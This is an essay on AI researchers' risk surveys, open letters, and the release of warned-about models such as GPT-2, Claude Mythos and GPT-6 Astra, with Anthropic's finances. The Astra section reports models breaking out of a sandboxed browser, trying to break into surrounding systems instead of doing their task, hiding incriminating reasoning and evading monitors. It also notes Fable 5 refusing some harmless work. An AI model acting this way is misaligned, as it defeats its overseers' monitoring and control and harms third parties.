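If exposure alone reduced fear of AI, researchers should have been the first to lose theirs. Many of them worked with language models years before ChatGPT, and they see new systems more closely than the public does. The longest-running record of their opinions is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times since 2016.

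### When machines will outperform people

In its survey, AI Impacts asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year by which the respondents, taken together, gave it a 50% chance of arriving. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and the years from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026.

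| Survey | Researchers | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

An unchanged forecast date gets one year closer each year. In the six years from 2016 to 2022, researchers' forecast date came eight years closer, so they had barely changed their minds. Over the next two years it came 19 years closer. Most of that shift happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Altman remembered people asking in that period why progress was so slow, but its speed seems to have surprised researchers.

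Some of the 2023 jump could be due to AI Impacts inviting authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. But the date moved another five years in 2024, when AI Impacts invited authors from the same six.

Each date also combines widely differing forecasts. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of the participants how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely the technology was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the 1,714 curves and found the year when the average reached 50%. A researcher who expected the technology in 2030 and one who expected it in 2150 both contributed to the 2047 result.

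Question wording also has a large effect. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. The gap is strange because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. On that approach, the 2023 respondents thought full automation was most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. The trend is more reliable than any of the dates because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical.

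### The chance of extinction or disempowerment

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median AI researcher surveyed in 2016 gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of machine intelligence on humanity would be "extremely bad" (for example, extinction). AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports the same median for 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a year of public warnings had led researchers to expect human-level AI much sooner, but had not changed their typical estimate of the danger.

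Another question asks how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares give the 2023 median as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. By the end of 2024, according to Portfolio, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

The median doubled, but this exaggerates the change because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If 51 of 101 researchers answer 5% and the other 50 answer 10%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%. If one person switches from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only about 0.05 percentage points. Something similar may have happened in the real survey. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, barely enough to put the median there. The 2.1-point rise in the mean better reflects how far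 opinion moved.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that in the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The pooled 2024 figure is at the top of that range. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority is very worried. In 2024, 26% put the chance at 25% or more.

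Researchers may not mean these percentages literally. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI lab "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. AI Impacts discusses the possibility that people unused to probabilities say 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. If researchers kept these habits from one survey to the next, the habits would distort the level of their estimates more than the trend.

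The estimates therefore show no habituation, but someone can assign a probability to extinction without feeling afraid or thinking about it much. An open question gives a better idea of what is on researchers' minds. A team at University College London put one to more than 4,000 of them, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. In the team's report, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "our survey suggests not". This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because a researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10% when asked and still worry more about other problems, such as deepfakes.

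Respondents to AI Impacts' own survey were also most concerned about present harms. In 2024, 83% thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same about powerful AI systems with badly chosen goals.

Support for safety work has grown. In 2016, 47% of the researchers surveyed wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68% in a similar survey, and in 2024 AI Impacts found that 72% supported more safety research. Respondents were judging against the level at the time, so if that level had risen, someone who gave the same answer in 2016 and 2024 would have wanted more safety work in 2024.

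In 2024, 34% of researchers said faster development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said slower development would, and 29% chose the current pace. The share who chose "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

### Who takes part

AI Impacts sent its 2024 invitation to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 responses remained. Because the 2024 median was so close to the line between 5% and 10%, a slightly different mix of respondents could have doubled it even if no one had changed their mind.

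People who fear AI may be more likely to answer surveys about it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying participants and by sending invitations that described the topic vaguely (as "the future of AI progress" in 2023) and didn't mention risk. It also checked the answers of people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median in 2023 was 5%, the same as everyone else's, so AI safety enthusiasts did not produce that result.

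In the 2023 survey, women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia also took part less often, but they expected machine intelligence sooner and rated the risk higher, so their lower participation probably made the overall results understate researchers' concern.

Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts surveys, which draw on conferences where these companies publish less and less. The results therefore give too little weight to the people who know most about unreleased models. Interviews with company insiders can't correct this, because those who agree to speak often have a warning to give.

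Critics also object to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part after reading them. He thought many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. This reply addresses the order of the questions, but asking for a probability of extinction may make extinction seem more plausible.

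### Other groups of experts

Experts disagree about AI risk partly because they know different things. In a 2025 survey of this disagreement, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. The least worried participants were also the least familiar with such ideas. If habituation to the arguments reduced concern, we would expect the opposite, but concerned people may simply read more about safety. AI Impacts, by contrast, found that people who had given the subject little thought estimated the same median risk as others.

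The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of their forecasts. If enough of the same people keep answering, the surveys could show whether individual experts become calmer after an AI release, which the AI Impacts surveys cannot. The institute can also check the forecasts against events.

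The institute's experts disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert expected AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century". But a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard mathematical problems, while another quarter put it at 30% or less.

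Framing can also affect forecasts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a question that made respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Anyone who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario described had no suitable answer.

A panel convened by MIT researchers gave more alarming answers, though to a question about a lower threshold of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. With practical safeguards, five still exceeded 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or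 more than $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can cost that much, so these estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

The MIT team used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and revise their answers. The team ran three rounds in late 2025, before the Hugging Face attack. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. Professional risk advisers may perceive more risk than others do, or may be better at judging it. IDM contrasts the study with an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

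Samples can be much more selective than this. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled people at a 2026 meeting on existential risk, and a commenter noted that such a group "selects for high concern about AI". The group's average answer can describe the AI safety movement but not the field of AI as a whole.

### Researchers in October 2026

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Cybernews, an online cybersecurity publication, conducted the survey of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% thought frontier development should slow down, 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace and 15.7% supported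 a temporary suspension, so "stopping" in Sandle's report meant a pause.

Together, the two groups make up 54.9%, or about 56 people. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the result does not establish that most researchers want a slowdown. Cybernews also accepted people who had contributed to papers that were not yet peer-reviewed, a looser criterion than publication at a leading conference.

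Support for a slowdown looks higher than in earlier surveys. It was 34% in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten researchers thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should. But the three questions differ, and Cybernews asked its question roughly a month after Astra's launch, while warnings from company insiders were in the news. Only repeating the same question in a calmer month could show whether opinion had shifted permanently.

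Researchers may also have changed their minds about AI that improves itself. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, half of the respondents thought the argument that machines doing AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion" was unlikely to be broadly correct. In October 2026, 26.2% of Cybernews' respondents thought AI could already help create better versions of itself with little human involvement, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. Nearly two-thirds considered it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

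Even so, more researchers chose human misuse as the biggest risk of the next decade (37.9%) than AI systems pursuing the wrong goals (20.4%). Almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more.

| Survey | Who answered | A result on risk |
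|---|---|---|
| Portfolio on AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals; 10% response rate | 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar |
| Karanam and Portfolio on University College London | More than 4,000 AI researchers; 4% response rate, according to AI Impacts | 3% named existential risk as their main concern |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 experts from research, policy, industry and civil society | 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
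| Alliancy on Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers, questioned online | More than 40% gave at least a 10% chance to catastrophe this century |

### The gap between experts and the public

Experts are much more hopeful than the public about AI in everyday life. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of American adults. According to Portfolio, Pew's figures for AI's effect on the United States as a whole were 56% and 17%.

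The question about jobs covers how people do their work but not how many people will be employed. An expert could expect AI to make accountants' work easier and also expect firms to employ fewer of them.

The public is gloomier about AI than experts are, even though it generally expects slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts. For example, the median member of the public thought generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while experts expected 18%. If the small model of surprise is right, people who expect slow progress will be startled more often.

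Experts may be more hopeful because they understand the technology, because they use it daily or because their careers depend on it. They may also expect to gain from it themselves. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, surveyed 350 experts, and 68% expected AI's productivity gains to go mainly to rich economies or to a small number of companies and other private actors. Members of the public who believed the same would have good reason to be less enthusiastic than AI engineers.

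### Three open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes one of the letter's questions: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk. No leading lab paused, and Musk launched his own AI company a few months later.

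The May 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety was much less demanding. It was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed it, as did Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement specified no action, so the executives could sign it without changing their plans, and their companies went on building more capable models.

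In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did people from well outside the field, including Prince Harry and the American political strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the largest AI companies did not sign, and development continued.

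The most prominent signatories had not grown used to AI. Bengio, for example, went from supporting a six-month pause to supporting an open-ended ban. But people who sign such letters are unusually worried, so their continued concern is weak evidence of what other researchers think. Their concern also didn't keep the subject in the news. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, reports that for most of the previous two years the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument, while most attention went to AI's economic promise and economic risks. AI Impacts' latest survey, which dates from those two years, found that respondents' estimates of extinction risk had not fallen.

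### The sceptics and the dispute over Astra

Some researchers were never alarmed because they did not think language models could lead to human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, argues that these models learn mainly from text and so lack a working model of the physical world. In his view, they cannot plan reliably or learn as efficiently as a child, and making them larger will not fix this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models perform well on problems similar to those in their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He thinks they also need explicit methods of reasoning.

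In March 2025, *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that many researchers saw AI companies' claims about imminent AGI as marketing. An AAAI survey of 475 people, two-thirds of them academics, found that most doubted that language models would lead to AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Those answers predate Astra by more than a year, but even in October 2026, 52.4% of Cybernews' respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough.

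In the same survey, 22.3% said that AGI already existed. Cybernews had defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Even with this shared definition, researchers disagreed about whether existing models qualified. Some respondents seem to have used the terms loosely, since 5.9% said that superintelligence already existed.

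People who believe AGI has arrived can accuse the sceptics of moving the goalposts, a familiar complaint about the AI effect. The ARC Prize Foundation built its puzzles to test abilities that AI lacked, but did not accept Astra's near-perfect score as proof of AGI. The sceptics can reply that a test only samples intelligence, so a system can pass it without the general ability it was meant to measure. Astra's much lower score with neutral software supports them, because a person who had mastered such puzzles would not need specially adapted tools.

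The standard has also moved in the companies' favour. Researchers could at least try to check whether a system met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but it is much harder to check whether an AGI "era" has begun, as the company's president suggested at Astra's launch. AI Impacts avoids much of this problem by asking almost the same question in each survey. Its standard, that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, is well above anything OpenAI claimed for Astra.

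AGI sceptics differ on how dangerous AI is. LeCun has long dismissed warnings of extinction, but Marcus signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause because he thought unreliable systems could also do serious damage. The Hugging Face attack supports Marcus's argument, since the models that carried it out did not need to meet anyone's definition of AGI to break into another company's systems.

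## How alarming models become commercial products

AI companies have issued some of the most specific warnings about their own models, then released those models or close relatives of them. This could calm the public even if nobody's fear has worn off, because people who first heard of a model as a threat later encounter it as a product they can subscribe to. This happened with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Both companies published their reasons.

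### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a model that could write coherent paragraphs of text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would publish only a much smaller version because it was worried about malicious uses of the full one.

In May OpenAI changed this to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. According to MIT Technology Review, the first was 8% of the size of the full model and the second about a quarter. A version half the full size followed in August. OpenAI staged the release to allow time between versions to study risks and benefits, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

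OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, along with five findings that Synced (2019) lists. Three were consistent with the February warning: people found GPT-2's writing convincing, bad actors could adapt the model for misuse, and its output was hard to detect. The other two were that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and that researchers needed standards for studying bias. The evidence on misuse came from versions up to half the size of the full model, and OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as such models wrote more reliably.

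Competition had also weakened the case for waiting, since withholding a model does little good once others can build it. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) noted that other developers had released larger models since August. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

OpenAI gave GPT-2 away, so sales cannot explain its release. For the two models of 2026, they might.

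### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in a 244-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was Anthropic's first model card for a model it was not selling. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, such as Amazon Web Services, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them fix their code before attackers had anything similar.

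In the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic said it wanted to offer "Mythos-class" models widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic announced on 9 June, used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the updated version of Mythos for vetted partners. As a safeguard, the system passed requests for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so the system would also divert some harmless scientific and security work. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

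The difference after those two months was the safeguards, which Anthropic had tested itself and had asked outsiders to attack. The model itself was no less dangerous. In a recent test, Mythos had taken 31 minutes to write a program exploiting a known flaw in the core of Windows.

The restricted version also became a product. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices for vetted organisations, starting at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. Security teams can also apply for stronger hacking abilities on Anthropic's ordinary models. By the autumn, this capability had become a separate line of business, although it had been a reason not to sell in April.

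### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned about Astra before launching it. On 7 August 2026, it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the "critical" rating, the first OpenAI had given to any model. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

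Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra. The evidence of danger had grown stronger since 7 August, so the case for release rested on the safeguards. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test OpenAI based on the Hugging Face attack, models had a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

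OpenAI ran these tests on its own product. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that about one attempt in twelve got past the model, though other filters might then have stopped it. OpenAI's monitoring systems, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, had become a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

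As with Mythos, access to Astra's most dangerous functions was limited. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI would at first give them only to a small group of testers.

| Model | Warning | Release | What had changed | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | No strong evidence of misuse; others had built similar models | Nothing |
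| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | New safeguards | The strongest cyber and biology functions |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | New safeguards and tests of them | The strongest cyber functions |

The interval between warning and release shrank from almost nine months to about two months and then to 27 days. Three well-known cases are too few to establish a trend, however, and the intervals aren't quite comparable because OpenAI had been building cyber safeguards since at least February 2026.

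Neither company named familiarity as a reason for release, but it may have played a part, since OpenAI once held back a model because it could write plausible paragraphs and now sells one that can break into computers. The difference also has a technical explanation. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters, so in 2019 OpenAI had to choose between publishing GPT-2 and keeping it private. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can refuse individual requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Selling access to a dangerous model is safer than releasing it for download, and it also earns the company money.

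### Why waiting becomes more expensive

The financial pressure to release new models reinforces itself. A new model brings in revenue, which attracts more investment, and the company commits that money to computing capacity it must pay for whether or not it has another model to sell.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The same article cites Morningstar figures that the price of processing text with AI had dropped by 97% since the end of 2024, and an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models were about four months behind proprietary ones. If rivals keep to their schedules, delaying a release by a month uses up about a quarter of that lead.

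The cost of a delay can be estimated from Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year and not revenue already booked. It was $9 billion at the end of 2025, as Patience (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In August, Reuters reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That later figure is unconfirmed, since it came from a single unnamed source. If it is right, the run rate grew over those seven months by an average factor of

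(65 ÷ 9)^(1/7) ≈ 1.33 per month, or about 33%.

If a safety problem had delayed everything by one month, the run rate on any later date would have matched the previous month's figure without the delay, which is about 75% (1 ÷ 1.33) as high. At the end of July it would have been about $49 billion instead of $65 billion. The company's total revenue up to that date would have been lower by one month's sales, about $5.4 billion (65 ÷ 12), rather than by the $16 billion difference in run rate.

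Figures from Anthropic's later filings make the $65 billion plausible. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September, an annual rate of $68 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) puts the run rate at $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later.

| Date | Run rate | Average monthly growth since the previous date | Effect of a one-month delay |
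|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | – | – |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | 39% | 28% lower |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion (unconfirmed) | 18% | 15% lower |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | 4–5% | 4% lower |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 14% | 12% lower |

A delay is therefore most expensive when a company is growing fastest, which is also when its models are probably improving fastest and most need checking. As growth slowed in late summer, the proportional cost of waiting a month fell to about a seventh of its spring level.

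Shifting the whole curve is a severe assumption. If Anthropic had held back only Fable 5, it would have kept selling its older models, and some customers would have waited. But customers who switched to OpenAI during the delay might never have come back, and the loss would then have lasted longer than the month.

The last part of the loop is computing capacity. By the time it went public, Anthropic had disclosed about $900.9 billion of commitments for computing and infrastructure, which Rijo describes as stretching over the next two decades. Spread evenly over that period, they would come to about $3.75 billion a month, though real payments won't be even. Yeni Şafak puts the firm commitments at no less than $417 billion, with cancellable and planned contracts making up much of the rest. Many of Anthropic's costs are fixed, while its customers pay mostly according to how much they use. As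 NDTV Profit reports in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warned that growth below expectations could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default.

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed this mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and to $2 billion of charges for matching donations. A company that underestimates demand has to rent at these higher prices. Booking early is cheaper if growth continues, but the company pays for idle machines if it has overestimated demand, and the commitment makes a pause harder to afford.

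Investors also react to slower growth. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion before it went public, after seeing some of its financial details. Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). Together with a private sale of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, this still brought in more than $107 billion, the most any company has raised by going public, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day. Most of the money raised will presumably pay for more computing, and the new shareholders will expect growth.

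Accidents are expensive too, so caution has commercial value. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. But a company that delays a release almost certainly bears the cost right away, whereas an accident may never happen, and much of the damage would fall on others if it did. A company that weighs only its own costs would therefore release too early from society's point of view. Companies don't always follow that incentive. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra for several weeks, and says its monitoring of the released model takes significant computing power.

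### More use, but not yet more profit

Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, about twice the number OpenAI had reported that February. Firms have adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 18% of firms used it in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026.

A rise of four percentage points in eight months is small compared with the growth in Anthropic's run rate, which increased about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and July. Much of the difference comes from firms that were already customers. Anthropic's "net revenue retention" was about 900% at the end of September, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. The number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 nine months later, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record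 $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Revenue growth is therefore poor evidence that reluctant firms have overcome their fears. It comes mostly from willing firms finding more uses for AI, above all in programming.

Revenue also doesn't measure the use of free models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, these models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, while nearly two-thirds of spending still went to Anthropic.

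Most firms do not yet report any effect of AI on their profits. McKinsey, a consultancy, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% did, the same share as a year earlier. Some firms may be buying AI because they expect it to raise profits later, or because their competitors have it. Managers can buy it for these reasons while still worrying about AI, just as a worried employee may use a chatbot because the boss expects it.

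These figures fit the part of Altman's two-week claim that concerns behaviour. After each warning, customers went on buying, and bought more.

### What the companies promise now

In December 2024, at a New York Times conference, Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". He expected the more serious safety concerns to come later, with superintelligence. Placing the danger after AGI makes AGI easier to sell. It is also consistent with the one-sentence statement on extinction risk he had signed a year and a half earlier, which did not specify which AI would be dangerous.

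In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

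The argument is reasonable for any single company, particularly if the others really would carry on, but every company can make it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each wait for the others to stop, none of them will, even if all three would prefer to. The original pledge had value partly because it did not depend on what rivals did, and so gave them one less reason to hurry.

Anthropic's position was similar when it prepared to go public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by an AI newsletter writer, concludes that the company would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads the company's core plan as having AI do more and more of the work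 of improving AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

That plan may soon trigger one of Anthropic's safety rules. The company told investors in an amendment filed on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Rijo reports that this would bring extra safety requirements. Anthropic conceded in the same prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that don't have them.

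Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, or 28%, are risk factors. SpaceX, which also develops AI and went public in June, had 38 out of more than 250, or at most about 15%. But Anthropic's 93 pages cover everything from losing key staff to the supply of chips from Taiwan, and Mowshowitz found that extinction came up only briefly. A long risk section could therefore reflect thorough legal work rather than worry about catastrophe.

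OpenAI still warns about the risks of its models, but its warnings are narrower and more definite than the extinction statement of 2023. Its August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), linked the Hugging Face attack and Astra to "growing risks", and *Path to Astra* calls for "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". These warnings concern one model and one kind of harm, and they list measures that would make release acceptable. Under OpenAI's rules, the label "Critical" is a reason to add safeguards and then continue, rather than to stop.

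Companies also give different reasons to different readers. *Path to Astra* does not mention revenue, prices or competitors, although OpenAI's sales would depend on the model it was written for. Anthropic discusses all three at length in its prospectus, where the law requires it to tell investors what could hurt the business. Companies are probably honest about the reasons they publish at a launch, but they leave out the financial ones.

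### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have long suspected that companies warn about their models to advertise them. Calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very powerful and brings free press coverage. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discusses accusations that OpenAI was trying to generate hype. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

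The releases of 2026 add grounds for this suspicion. Anthropic published 244 pages about a product that nobody could buy, then sold a version of it two months later at twice the price of its Opus models. Seven months after the warning, the company's founders sold 23.6 million of their own shares, worth nearly $2 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also tells investors that its share sale is a step towards reducing the risks of AI, which makes its warnings part of the case for buying the shares.

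The warnings do not seem to have been only marketing, since some of the claims held up when outsiders examined them. OpenAI's research partners confirmed that people could find GPT-2's text as credible as articles in The New York Times, though the predicted wave of misuse had not come by the time of the full release. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the original decision on the grounds that faking text had never been so easy. Willison was not one of the trusted partners and had no access to Mythos, but he still found its security risks credible. Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws during one evaluation, and OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can check whether they are real. The Hugging Face attack happened to another company, and OpenAI is very unlikely to have arranged it as publicity.

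If the warnings were only marketing, the companies would also be unlikely to risk much business over them. Fable 5 refuses some legitimate requests, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to hacking, which paying customers usually dislike. Anthropic has also refused to give the American military unrestricted access to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic said could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue.

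A sceptic can answer that a reputation for responsibility is worth paying for, especially when the customers are banks and governments. That may be true, but it weakens the original accusation, because a company that spends heavily on being careful is still being careful, even if it does so for its image. The sceptic can fairly doubt that the company would continue if the cost rose, and Anthropic gave good reason for that doubt when it removed its pause pledge.

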